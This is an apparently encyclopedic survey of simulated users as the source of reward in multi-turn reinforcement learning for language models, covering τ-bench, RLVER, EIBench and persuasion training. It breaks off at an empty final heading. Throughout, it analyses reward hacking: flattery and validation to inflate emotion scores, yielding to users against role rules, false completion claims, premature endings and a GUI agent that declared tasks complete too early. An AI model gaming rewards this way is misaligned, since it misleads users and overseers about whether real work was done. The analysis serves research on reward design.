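# Simulated users as the source of reward in multi-turn reinforcement learning

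## What a simulated user does in reinforcement learning, and where the reward can come from

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test another language model without a human participant. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, each attempt is a whole conversation instead of a single answer. This training requires something to play the user and something to score the conversation. One language model can do both, and whether to use it that way is an important design choice.

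### A conversation as a training episode

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service assistants, give the simulated user a written instruction that the assistant never sees. One instruction describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both sums. (Davis is also in debt, sad and very brief.)

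In one possible conversation on this task, the simulated user asks for the return and the exchange together. The assistant asks for a name and postcode, looks up the order, and finds in the shop's rules that a delivered order allows one return or one exchange but not both. It reports that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The simulated user picks the return, and the assistant calls the shop's return function and confirms. The simulated user then sends a stop signal that ends the episode.

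The assistant under training is the policy. A turn is one user message and the policy's response, and a rollout is one complete conversation. The state is the situation in which the policy must act. The policy sees only part of it: the conversation so far, the shop's rules and whatever its tools have returned. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) models τ-bench as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. The hidden state has a database part and a user part. The user part holds the user's identity, the preferences revealed so far and the progress of the dialogue.

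A reward can come once, at the end, as in τ-bench, or after every turn. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which provides eight training environments with simulated users, gives each turn its own reward and compares ways of totalling them. If two three-turn rollouts each earn one point, one in its first turn and the other in its last, plain addition scores both at 1. If each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, the first rollout still scores 1 but the second scores 0.64, so training favours policies that help sooner. In the paper's experiments, how the whole rollout was scored mattered more than fine distinctions between turns.

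### The simulated user as part of the environment

Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the user's messages and a₁, a₂ and so on for the policy's replies. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, express the probability of a conversation as a product in which the two speakers alternate:

P(conversation) = U(u₁) × π(a₁ | u₁) × U(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) × …

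Here U is the simulated user's probability of producing a message given everything before it, and π is the same probability for the policy. Training changes only π. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the U terms drop out when we differentiate it with respect to the policy's parameters, because they don't contain those parameters. The policy therefore never learns to produce the user's words. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) likewise freezes the simulated user and leaves its messages out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

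The U terms still determine which conversations take place. Training raises the average reward over conversations drawn from the whole product, and a different U would put the same policy in different conversations. If the simulated user always states everything at the outset, for instance, the policy has no occasion to learn to ask clarifying questions. In this respect the simulated user is part of the environment, like the shop's database. Yao and colleagues model both as state transitions, deterministic for the database and random for the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions in text, likewise groups a user's reply with webpages and terminal output.

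The choice of U can change the agent's success rate even when the simulated user does not determine the reward. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant and τ-bench's automatic check as the scorer, and changed only the model that played the user. Success on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The size of this gap is approximate because each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation above three points, and the newer model's training data may have included the tasks. Phan and colleagues report a larger gap between human and simulated users. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of its τ-bench conversations with human users and in 82.4% to 84.4% of those with users played by three frontier models.

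They also used the same algorithm to train one policy with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, a simulated user they had built from human conversations. The policy trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine simulated users that weren't used to train either policy, averaging 29.54 against 26.10.

In a coupled design, the simulated user U also supplies the reward, so it determines both which conversations occur and the reward each one receives.

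### From rewards to updates

Most of the recent work turns rewards into changes in the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics problems. The policy produces a group of rollouts from the same starting point, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward r with those of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

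A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the simplest version, a positive advantage raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in that rollout and a negative one lowers it, with a cap on how much a single update can change that probability. The cap comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each reward with the prediction of a separately trained value model. GRPO uses the group average instead of that prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves the memory the value model would occupy.

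Suppose a simulated user rates four conversations 5, 4, 4 and 3. Subtracting the mean of 4 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.71 gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Ratings of 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9 give the same advantages, as does adding a point to each original rating. Leniency alone therefore does no harm, but a slight, consistent preference for one kind of reply can affect the policy as much as a strong one. If all four conversations get the same rating, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

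### Why developers simulate users

Training on groups of rollouts takes far more conversations than people can readily supply. This shortage predates language models. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) estimated that a typical recorded corpus held about a thousand dialogues, while a statistical dialogue system needed about ten thousand. They trained their own system on 60,000 simulated dialogues and tested it in 160 dialogues with people. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) points out that a program can generate unlimited dialogues, each in less time than a dialogue with a human takes.

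Even a large archive of recorded conversations cannot replace a simulated user, because it doesn't show how a customer would have answered a question that nobody asked. A central reason for simulation, according to Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, is that the policy can try conversations that the data do not contain. Some of these will go badly, especially early in training, so it is better to have them with a simulator than with customers. The 2007 system started from a random policy, and Naous and colleagues still describe simulation as a way to improve an assistant before real users meet it.

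However, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the difference between simulated users and people the major limitation of training dialogue policies in simulation.

### From explicit goals to free-form ratings

Early work in this area concerned spoken dialogue systems for tasks such as finding a restaurant. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, treated the design of such a system as an optimisation problem, with states, actions and an objective function to score the dialogue. Some early simulated users chose each move from the system's last move alone, so their moves could be inconsistent with what the user wanted. Schatzmann and colleagues gave their simulated user an explicit goal made of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number).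 A stack of pending moves, called the agenda, kept the simulated user's moves consistent with that goal. If the system misrecognised the request and offered a wine bar, a correction went on top of the stack. The reward was 20 points for a completed task minus one point per turn, values that Schatzmann and colleagues called arbitrary. The policy trained this way completed 145 of 160 dialogues with people.

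The simulated user's goal was stored as data, so a program could check whether a dialogue had succeeded without asking the simulated user. In the film-ticket simulator of Li and colleagues, a dialogue succeeded if the policy answered all the user's questions and booked tickets that met the constraints within a maximum number of turns. Writing such a rule still takes judgement. When no showing met the constraints and the policy correctly said so, Li and colleagues counted the dialogue as a failure, though they granted that one could argue the opposite. They also thought hand-written rules were safer than a simulated user learned from data, because a policy could learn its loopholes and make "false dialogues" pass as successes.

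With a language model, a paragraph of instructions like the one for Mei Davis is enough to simulate a user in an open-ended conversation, so the user's behaviour no longer has to be written by hand. The same model can also output a numerical rating of how satisfied the simulated user is, or of how a reply made the user feel. Agenda-based programs had no comparable way to rate tact or clarity. These free-form ratings can therefore serve as reward, even in conversations that have no correct outcome to check.

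### Three sources of reward

Suppose the policy tells Davis the return has gone through but never calls the return function. In τ-bench, the simulated user cannot see the policy's interactions with the database, so its satisfaction rating would be based on the confirmation message and might well be the maximum. A ground-truth check, which computes the reward by comparing the outcome with known facts, would find the database unchanged and give a reward of zero. A separate judge, a second model that scores the conversation without taking part in it, could catch the omission if its designers gave it the log of tool calls, but the dialogue alone would give it no more information than the simulated user has.

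More than one of these sources can apply to the same conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) treats the simulated user, the assistant and the automatic reward as separate components of τ-bench, and adds a questionnaire in which human or simulated users judge the assistant after the conversation. The automatic reward and the user's judgment can disagree.

Naous and colleagues train a simulated user to write a hidden evaluation, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each of its messages, and they reward the policy with the average rating. RLVER, a training method from 2025, uses an emotion score in much the same way. This approach is appealing partly because it takes less computation. In the experiments of Naous and colleagues, training with a separate 14-billion-parameter judge took 2.24 times as much computation as training on the simulated user's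 own ratings. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the danger that the policy will optimise for the simulated user's approval instead of success at the task.

**A separate judge** can supply the reward. It may give one score to a whole conversation or score each reply as it comes. Suh and colleagues, whose work Naous and colleagues compare with their own, use one score for the whole conversation. The judge's instructions can include criteria that a user would not think to apply.

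The reward can come from a ground-truth check. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 only if the final database matches the one correct result and the policy's messages contain the required information, which for Davis means both sums of money. In most of Qian and colleagues' environments, a language model also writes the user's replies while fixed rules decide whether the policy has completed the task. Their persuasion environment is an exception because it has no verifiable answer. Completion, and therefore the reward, depends on whether the simulated user's attitude changes.

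Some designs fall between these types. In one by Phan and colleagues, the reward comes from the task, but the simulated user also influences the update without giving a score. A coaching model receives the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and writes a short note on how the policy could have replied better. A copy of the policy, given the note, recomputes the probability of each word in the original reply, and training gives more weight to the words that the note makes more probable.

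In a more common intermediate case, a separate model judges the full transcript, including the simulated user's thanks and complaints. If the judge treats "perfect, thank you" as a sign of success, the simulated user's approval raises the score. Deleting the user's messages would prevent this, but it would also hide the user's requests from the judge.

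## Emotion and satisfaction scores reported by the simulated user

RLVER (Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards) is a simple coupled design. One language model plays a person with a problem and keeps a running score of how that person feels, and the final score becomes the reward. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced the method at Tencent in July 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted to train empathy, for which there is no answer key.

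RLVER builds on SAGE, a test described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) by many of the same researchers. In SAGE, a simulated user talks to a language model about a personal difficulty, and the user's final emotion score is the model's grade. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* compared 18 models this way. RLVER uses the same simulated user for training, with the grade as the reward.

### From a reply to a score

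Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, which it may hint at but must not reveal. A language model writes the persona from three lines of everyday talk and a few character traits. It then writes a background to fit the hidden intention, covering what happened, who was in conflict and what the person has already tried. The background also lists which kinds of reply will raise the character's emotion and which will lower it. Much of the scoring standard is therefore set before the conversation begins.

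Each training scenario gives the simulated user one of eight hidden intentions. The user may want deep empathy, a patient listener, sincere praise for something they did, practical advice, a critical analysis of what went wrong, an explanation of other people's behaviour, help with self-reflection, or agreement that they were not at fault. Each intention appears in 57 to 66 of the 500 scenarios.

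After each reply from the policy, the language model behind the simulated user first acts as an "emotion analyzer". It works out what the reply is meant to convey, whether that fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. It then gives a number from −10 to +10, which SAGE adds to a running emotion score between 0 and 100. The score falls into one of five bands, each with its own manner of speaking. For instance, the character is fairly negative between 10 and 40, and says thank you and goodbye at 100. The same model then writes the character's next message, using the analysis and the band. Because the model rates the reply before writing the message, the message's tone should match the rating.

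The conversation ends when the user is fully satisfied, when the score drops to zero or when it reaches the turn limit (ten in the main description, eight in the list of settings). The reward is

r = final emotion score / 100

and in the experiments it applies to the whole conversation.

### One conversation with scores

Wang and colleagues present a conversation about an idea that failed to win support at work. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel that the other person is determined to help. The paper gives no scores for this conversation, so the scores here, which start at 40, are illustrative.

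The user says that neither the boss nor the colleagues liked the idea. The policy replies that being shut down in front of everyone must have hurt, and that it is there to listen. This offers support but no praise, so the score rises 6 points, to 46. The user adds that the boss said the idea lacked depth. The policy answers that an idea based on solid expertise deserves a fair chance, and the score rises 8 points, to 54. The user then asks how to turn things around, and the policy suggests a private talk with the boss or a second pitch and offers to help prepare. This is useful but not what the user most wants, so the score rises 3 points, to 57. Finally, the user admits to still lacking confidence. The policy says that speaking up took courage and was a form of leadership, whether or not anyone recognises it. This matches the hidden intention, so the score rises the full 10 points, to 67.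 If the conversation stops here, the reward is 0.67.

The policy's replies include no question about what the idea was. They praise the user's professional judgment without evidence about whether the boss had a point, and no step of the scoring procedure checks whether the praise was deserved.

### Results with the training user and with a stricter one

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, played the user. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with both PPO and GRPO, and with and without an instruction to write private reasoning before each reply. The table compares these results with those of two commercial models. A conversation fails if the final emotion score is below 10.

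| Model | Sentient Benchmark (0–100) | Failed conversations | Casual chat (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

Training did little harm to the best policy's performance on other tasks. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8% to 76.6%, its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

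The 79.2 measures how well the policy earns its training reward in unfamiliar scenarios, because the Sentient Benchmark is SAGE. Its 100 scenarios are new to the policy, but DeepSeek-V3 again plays the user, with the same eight hidden intentions and the same scoring method. The casual-chat test differs slightly more from training. It keeps the SAGE method but gives the users other intentions, such as passing the time on a shared interest. On this test the best policy scores almost 19 points below GPT-4o, although the two are level on the main benchmark.

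Wang and colleagues also trained policies with a stricter simulated user, which discloses less about itself and gives points only for replies that address its hidden intention. It reacted favourably to 33.1% of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary version. Training with the stricter user produced worse policies. On the standard benchmark, the policy with thinking scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the policy without thinking scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. The policies trained with the ordinary user also scored higher when tested with the stricter user, by 59.6 to 44.7 with thinking and by 47.7 to 25.9 without.

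They suggest that a weak policy rarely pleases a strict user, so it gets too little feedback to discover what works. However, the stricter user was both harder to read and harder to please, so the conversations and the grading changed together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. With a separate source of reward, researchers could have changed one and held the other fixed.

### What "verifiable" means here

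The name comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs code against tests. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because every change follows from prescribed reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the goal. They also call it deterministic, and contrast it with learned reward models, which they consider opaque.

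The written reasoning is useful because a researcher can read why a reply earned 8 points and disagree. But DeepSeek-V3 writes both the reasoning and the number, so comparing them shows only whether the model followed its instructions. There is no outside fact to check the 8 against, unlike in τ-bench, where the final state of the database shows whether the task was completed. Getting the same score repeatedly would not prove it correct either, because the model could make the same error each time. As a learned neural network, DeepSeek-V3 may also give plausible reasons for a score that depends partly on something else, such as a preference for a certain style.

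The scores have some external support. Wang and colleagues cite a strong correlation with ratings of empathy in individual utterances and with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychotherapy research questionnaire that measures how well one person feels understood by another. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* also reports close agreement with the simulated user's inner thoughts, but this is weaker evidence because the same language model produces both the thoughts and the scores. All of these results come from existing models that had not been trained to raise the score. A policy trained to raise it may learn to do so in ways that would not improve its questionnaire results. RLVER's scores come from a prompted model, whereas some other simulated users learn their ratings from logs of real conversations.

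### Did the policy exploit the score?

Wang and colleagues argue that the model did not learn to earn points with stock replies, partly because the simulated users were so varied. If one user wants hard analysis and another wants applause, no stock reply should satisfy both. This protection depends on users withholding points from replies that miss their hidden intention, and the ordinary simulated user was lenient with such replies. The researchers say it may respond well to general encouragement that does not address its goal. DeepSeek-V3 also plays every user, so varying the personas does not remove the biases they share.

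The changes in the policy's behaviour fit this worry. According to DeepSeek-V3's labels, praise and deep empathy became much more common in the policy's replies during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Deep empathy rose more than eightfold in the PPO run with thinking. Yet in 184 of the 500 training scenarios the user wants advice, a critical analysis or an explanation of other people's behaviour. Wang and colleagues interpret the shift as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, noting that praise and empathy came to raise the emotion score and that the little advice the policy still gave became better timed. But that evidence also comes from the simulated user, and the same pattern would appear if warm encouragement raised the score for nearly every user. Averages over all users cannot distinguish the two readings, but scores broken down by hidden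 intention would help.

With PPO, the thinking policy at first wrote less than the version without thinking, and its replies grew only after its scores were already high. This is good evidence against padding, a common shortcut when a language model does the grading. But flattery is the more obvious shortcut when the reward is the user's mood, and because flattery can be brief, reply length does not rule it out. In 66 of the training scenarios the user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, and in another 57 the user wants praise. Validation is therefore the intended way to score well in about a quarter of the scenarios. Other researchers have since varied this share to see how it affects the policy.

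The best evidence for these scores comes from a language model that graded the conversations against written criteria but did not play the user. All the trained policies improved on all five abilities it assessed. The PPO policy with thinking scored 3.56 out of 5 for depth of empathy and 3.44 for insight into the user's situation. Some of these criteria favour validating language, but others call for specific plans or for noticing a pattern across several events, so encouragement alone would not meet them.

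### An audit with adversarial users

SAGE's users are honest and mostly cooperative. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, May 2026) is an audit that uses dishonest or uncooperative users instead. Its benchmark has six types of adversarial conversation, including ones where users gaslight the policy, escalate the conflict or press for unconditional validation, and its scoring penalises formulaic replies. The audit ran 480 conversations across eight conditions: two RLVER policies and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without thinking.

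The RLVER policy trained with PPO and thinking had an average final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, a large and statistically significant difference. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected the user's hidden intention 47% more often. So the training did not produce a policy that works only with friendly users.

A second measure, the Emotional Consistency Score, assesses how well the policy keeps track of the user's emotional state, separately from whether it improves that state. The trained policy's score was not significantly different from the untrained model's (p = 0.650), even though training had made it better at improving how simulated users felt. S K and colleagues limit this finding to observable behaviour with this family of simulated users, and do not treat it as evidence about the policy's internal understanding or its fitness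 for clinical use.

The final score here is still a simulated user's emotion. A penalty on formulaic replies discourages stock reassurance, but it would not by itself penalize a fluent, specific reply that gives a manipulative user exactly what they demand. Scores also run high. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model got 0.761 from these hostile users, while Qwen2.5-7B got the equivalent of 0.133 from RLVER's supposedly easier ones. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, and a policy at 0.963 is too close to the maximum for the score to show much further improvement.

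### EIBench: two scores and a realistic target

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang et al., June 2026), from Nanjing University and Alibaba, keeps the coupled design but changes how the simulated user assigns scores. It has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios. Across these scenarios, the policy must comfort someone in distress, win back trust after its own mistake, build rapport with a stranger, and hold a boundary under pressure, for example when a customer demands a refund after the deadline.

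The simulated user tracks negative emotion and the state of the relationship separately, each from 0 to 100, because a person can calm down without coming to trust the other party. RLVER already limited each change to 10 points, and EIBench also defines what a change of each size requires. A generic acknowledgement earns 1 or 2 points, and a reply that deals concretely with the user's concern earns 3 to 5. Changes of 6 to 8 points require replies that shift the user's position, normally after several good turns, and larger changes should be rare. The simulated user is instructed not to accept apologies too quickly and to penalise repeated strategies, lecturing and overlong replies.

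Each scenario also has three anchors on both scales: where the user starts, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. A language model proposes the anchors and a second one checks them. The final value x on each scale then becomes a score between −1 and +1:

f(x) = (x − start) / (success − start), if x has moved towards success

f(x) = −(x − start) / (failure − start), if x has moved towards failure

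Values beyond an anchor count as +1 or −1, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Suppose a customer starts with a negative emotion of 75 and a relationship score of 15, and success means reaching 30 and 50. If the conversation ends at 57 and 36, negative emotion has fallen by 18 of the 45 points needed for success (0.4) and the relationship score has risen by 21 of the 35 needed (0.6), so the reward is 0.5.

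In RLVER, the reward rises with the simulated user's happiness, up to a score of 100. In EIBench, the success anchor for a refused refund is a calmer customer who is still willing to talk, and making the customer happier than that doesn't increase the reward. This limit weakens the incentive to hack the reward by promising whatever the user wants.

An anchor does not remove the incentive to give in, because giving in may still be the easiest way to reach it. In one scenario, Lin is furious with a mutual friend named Sam and wants Wei, the policy's character, to drop Sam from a weekend plan. Wei's profile forbids this, and also forbids mentioning that Sam's mother is in hospital. In the abbreviated prompt that Zhu and colleagues print, the simulated user receives Lin's profile but not Wei's. If Wei agrees to drop Sam, Lin's anger can fall and the reward can rise, and neither score reflects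 that the policy broke a rule in Wei's profile.

In Zhu and colleagues' refund example, the untrained policy keeps repeating the 14-day rule and ends with a reward of −0.81. The trained policy learns that the real problem is a missing feature, offers to log a request for a fix and apply a credit, and ends with +0.38. They present the offer as a solution within the shop's policy. The second conversation is better, but the customer's mood would improve just as much if the credit never arrived.

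### Credit for individual turns

RLVER gives the whole conversation one reward, so a tactless second reply gets the same credit as the good replies that rescued the conversation. EIBench already has the information needed to separate them, since the simulated user updates both scores after every turn. Zhu and colleagues turn each update into a turn reward p, half the fall in negative emotion plus half the rise in the relationship score, divided by 100. They add it to the usual GRPO advantage in centred form:

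advantage of a turn = advantage of the rollout + 15 × (p − average p in that rollout)

Suppose a three-turn conversation has a rollout advantage of 0.5 and turn rewards of 0.03, −0.03 and 0.06, which average 0.02. If each reward's difference from the average is multiplied by 15 and added to the rollout advantage, the three turns receive 0.65, −0.25 and 1.10. Training then discourages the second reply even though the conversation as a whole went well. Because the average is subtracted, the adjustments sum to zero, so they shift credit between turns without changing how the conversation compares with others in its group.

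The method needs no extra calls to a judge model. Zhu and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which limits the size of the advantages when scores are nearly identical.

With Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, training raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale from −100 to +100. The score reached only −4.9 when training left out the turn rewards, +10.0 when it left out centring, and +14.4 when it left out the lower limit on the standard deviation. The turn rewards made a much larger difference here than finer distinctions between turns did in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, perhaps because one emotional conversation can contain both serious mistakes and recoveries.

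### How far the gains carry over

Zhu and colleagues tested their policies with simulated users that had played no part in training. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved from −23.7 to +16.6, nearly as large a gain as with Qwen3-Max, the user it was trained with. The larger policy, trained from Qwen3-32B, gained 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max but only 13.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored above all 15 untrained models in the comparison, including the leading commercial ones, when Qwen3-Max was the user, but below seven of them when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. The 8-billion-parameter policy lost most in the scenarios about comfort and rapport, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the two simulated users weighing warmth differently.

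Both policies also gained about 12 points on SAGE, where DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, but the larger one reached only 39.6. RLVER's much smaller policy started from a similarly low score and reached 79.2 after training with DeepSeek-V3 as the user. The two projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison (only about a quarter of EIBench's training concerns emotional support, for example), but the gap suggests that a good part of RLVER's result depends on training and testing with the same simulated user.

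A model also ranks higher when it plays the simulated user itself. Of 15 models, Qwen3-Max ranks third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks second with itself and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Without those self-ratings, the two rankings correlate closely (0.93).

Zhu and colleagues compared the rankings with human judgment by having 42 people play the user in 4,416 paired comparisons. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. People's top two choices were Gemini models that both simulated users had ranked lower, apparently because those models spoke as if they were on the user's side and not as outside helpers. The comparisons covered only the 15 untrained models, so they do not show whether people would also prefer models trained to raise a simulated user's scores.

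## Completion claims, consent and the end of the conversation as reward

A simulated user can declare an outcome instead of rating the conversation. It can say that its problem is solved, that the conversation is over, or that it agrees to buy or to take a follow-up call. The appeal of this is clearest in sales and fundraising, where the developer wants agreement.

### From a declaration to a reward

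Suppose the simulated user is instructed to add a fixed marker to its message once it agrees to buy. After each turn, a program searches the message for the marker and, if it is there, ends the conversation and records a reward of 1. If the conversation reaches its turn limit without the marker, the reward is 0. If one of the four conversations in a GRPO group ends in a purchase, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so that conversation gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

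The three failures get the same −0.58 even if one user was a single objection away from buying and another left in anger. An emotion score would separate them. If nobody buys, or everybody does, the policy learns nothing from the group. The reward also depends on a single message. In RLVER one reply can move the score by at most 10 points out of 100, but here one "yes" moves the reward from 0 to 1 and ends the conversation, so nothing afterwards can lower it. A policy therefore gains by getting that "yes" early, whether or not it has done the work.

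In older simulators, such as the travel-booking one in *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a conversation still had to meet the user's stored goal to count as a success. When a language model plays the user, a declaration of success is only that model's judgment of the conversation.

### Acceptance as a training reward

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the simulated user's declared decision as a training reward. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, must persuade simulated people who have hidden reasons to resist. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants a senior doctor, Marcus Webb, to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. Any hint that the motive is administrative makes Webb resist more. A larger model plays Webb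 and can mark its reply with a decision. The policy receives +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection.

Several rules make the reward harder to trigger early. The simulated person is told that a vague promise to sort something out later does not resolve a concern. A program deletes any decision marker the policy writes, so the policy cannot mark its own success. If the simulated person accepts conditionally, the conversation continues for about two more exchanges, in which the policy can try to settle the remaining condition.

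Liu and colleagues add a separate judge's score for the policy's strategy and a turn reward that tracks the simulated person's beliefs. After each reply, a program copies the conversation and uses the copy to ask the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no", discards the copy and rewards any rise in the average difference between them. This turn reward works much like a satisfaction score, so the experiment compares such a score with a declared event as a reward. The table gives the outcomes in 120 new scenarios with the same model playing the simulated person.

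| Training reward | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Decision and judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Beliefs only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The policy trained on beliefs alone made people receptive but often didn't get them to agree fully. Belief reward and acceptance were also linked to different behaviour. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance but earned the least belief reward of any conversational move. Open questions about the person's concerns earned the most belief reward and had no significant link with acceptance. The belief signal helped partly because outcomes were sparse. Without this signal, all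 four conversations had the same outcome reward in 21% of groups, rising to about 35% late in training.

Acceptance was both the training reward and the test measure here. The policy also did well with simulated people not used in training, gaining full acceptance in 75% of 60 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but no humans took part. Liu and colleagues looked for reward hacking by checking whether the decision reward rose while the judge's strategy score fell, and in the main run both rose. However, the judge assessed whether the policy asked good questions, addressed the person's concerns and changed its approach after pushback. It did not check facts, so a policy that invented a trial result to convince Webb could score well on both measures.

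People who promise a donation do not always pay it. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) therefore trained a charity fundraiser with a reward that weights agreement at 0.4, the amount donated at 0.4 and a penalty for donors changing their minds at 0.2. Small neural networks estimated all three from the dialogue. The agreement network explained only 1.5% of the variation in its target, which was not significantly above zero, so much of the training reward was close to noise. The reported improvements, including fewer changes of mind, are measured by the same estimated rewards. In a sample dialogue, the fundraiser asks how much the simulated donor will give, and the donor replies as if it were the fundraiser, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The system labels this reply as the donor naming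 an amount.

### Conversations that end too early

In τ-bench, the simulated user's stop signal ends the conversation but does not determine the reward. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the signal can still cause problems. An agent lists the details of a flight from Dallas to Newark and asks the user to confirm. The simulated user tells it to go ahead and adds the stop signal to the same message, so the conversation ends before the agent can book the flight.

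Premature endings distort training whether the reward is the stop signal or a ground-truth check. If it were the stop signal, the policy would earn 1 for a flight that it never booked. Training would then favour promising a booking over making one, because only the booking requires a correct tool call. A ground-truth check would correctly find no booking and give 0, but this would penalise a policy that had only asked for confirmation.

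Shim and colleagues added two safeguards to their simulated user. A tracker records which parts of the user's goal have come up, and if the user tries to stop too soon, another model adds the missing information to the user's message. An ending verifier, also a language model, then checks whether the agent still has something to do or confirm. If so, it removes the stop signal and the conversation continues. They scored agents on the final state of the database, so the stop signal was neither a training reward nor the test measure.

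Other researchers have changed the simulated user's instructions in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench in which some simulated users have their own tools. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test a system that blocks agents from taking forbidden actions. Under their amended instructions, neither the user's consent nor the agent's promise counts as completion. In *InfoPO* (2026), the instructions for telecom support tell the user to stop only when the goal is actually complete. If the task requires an "excellent" connection speed, a test result of "good" is not enough.

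The telecom user can run the speed test itself, so it can base its declaration on evidence. A user booking a flight cannot check the booking, so a false confirmation would still satisfy the amended instructions. As in τ-bench, the stop signal does not determine the score.

The end of a conversation may not indicate success. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), another test of tool-using agents, the simulated user ends the conversation when it decides that the task is complete or impossible. A reward for reaching the end would therefore also reward a policy for persuading the user to give up.

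*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports that an agent did learn to exploit the ending of an episode. Agents in the study navigated screens with two kinds of action, "click" and "complete", and most of the reward depended on the final turn. One agent began to choose "complete" too soon, and its episodes became much shorter while its reward rose rapidly. The researchers responded by training mainly on clicks. That agent could declare the task complete itself, whereas a policy in conversation has to get the simulated user to do so.

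Developers can also train the simulated user itself to end conversations at the right time. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulated user for stopping once all its goals are met and penalises it for stopping earlier. *CustomerSim* (2026) includes conversation length in the reward for simulated shoppers, to keep them from abandoning the conversation in the first turn.

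### Customers who do not walk away

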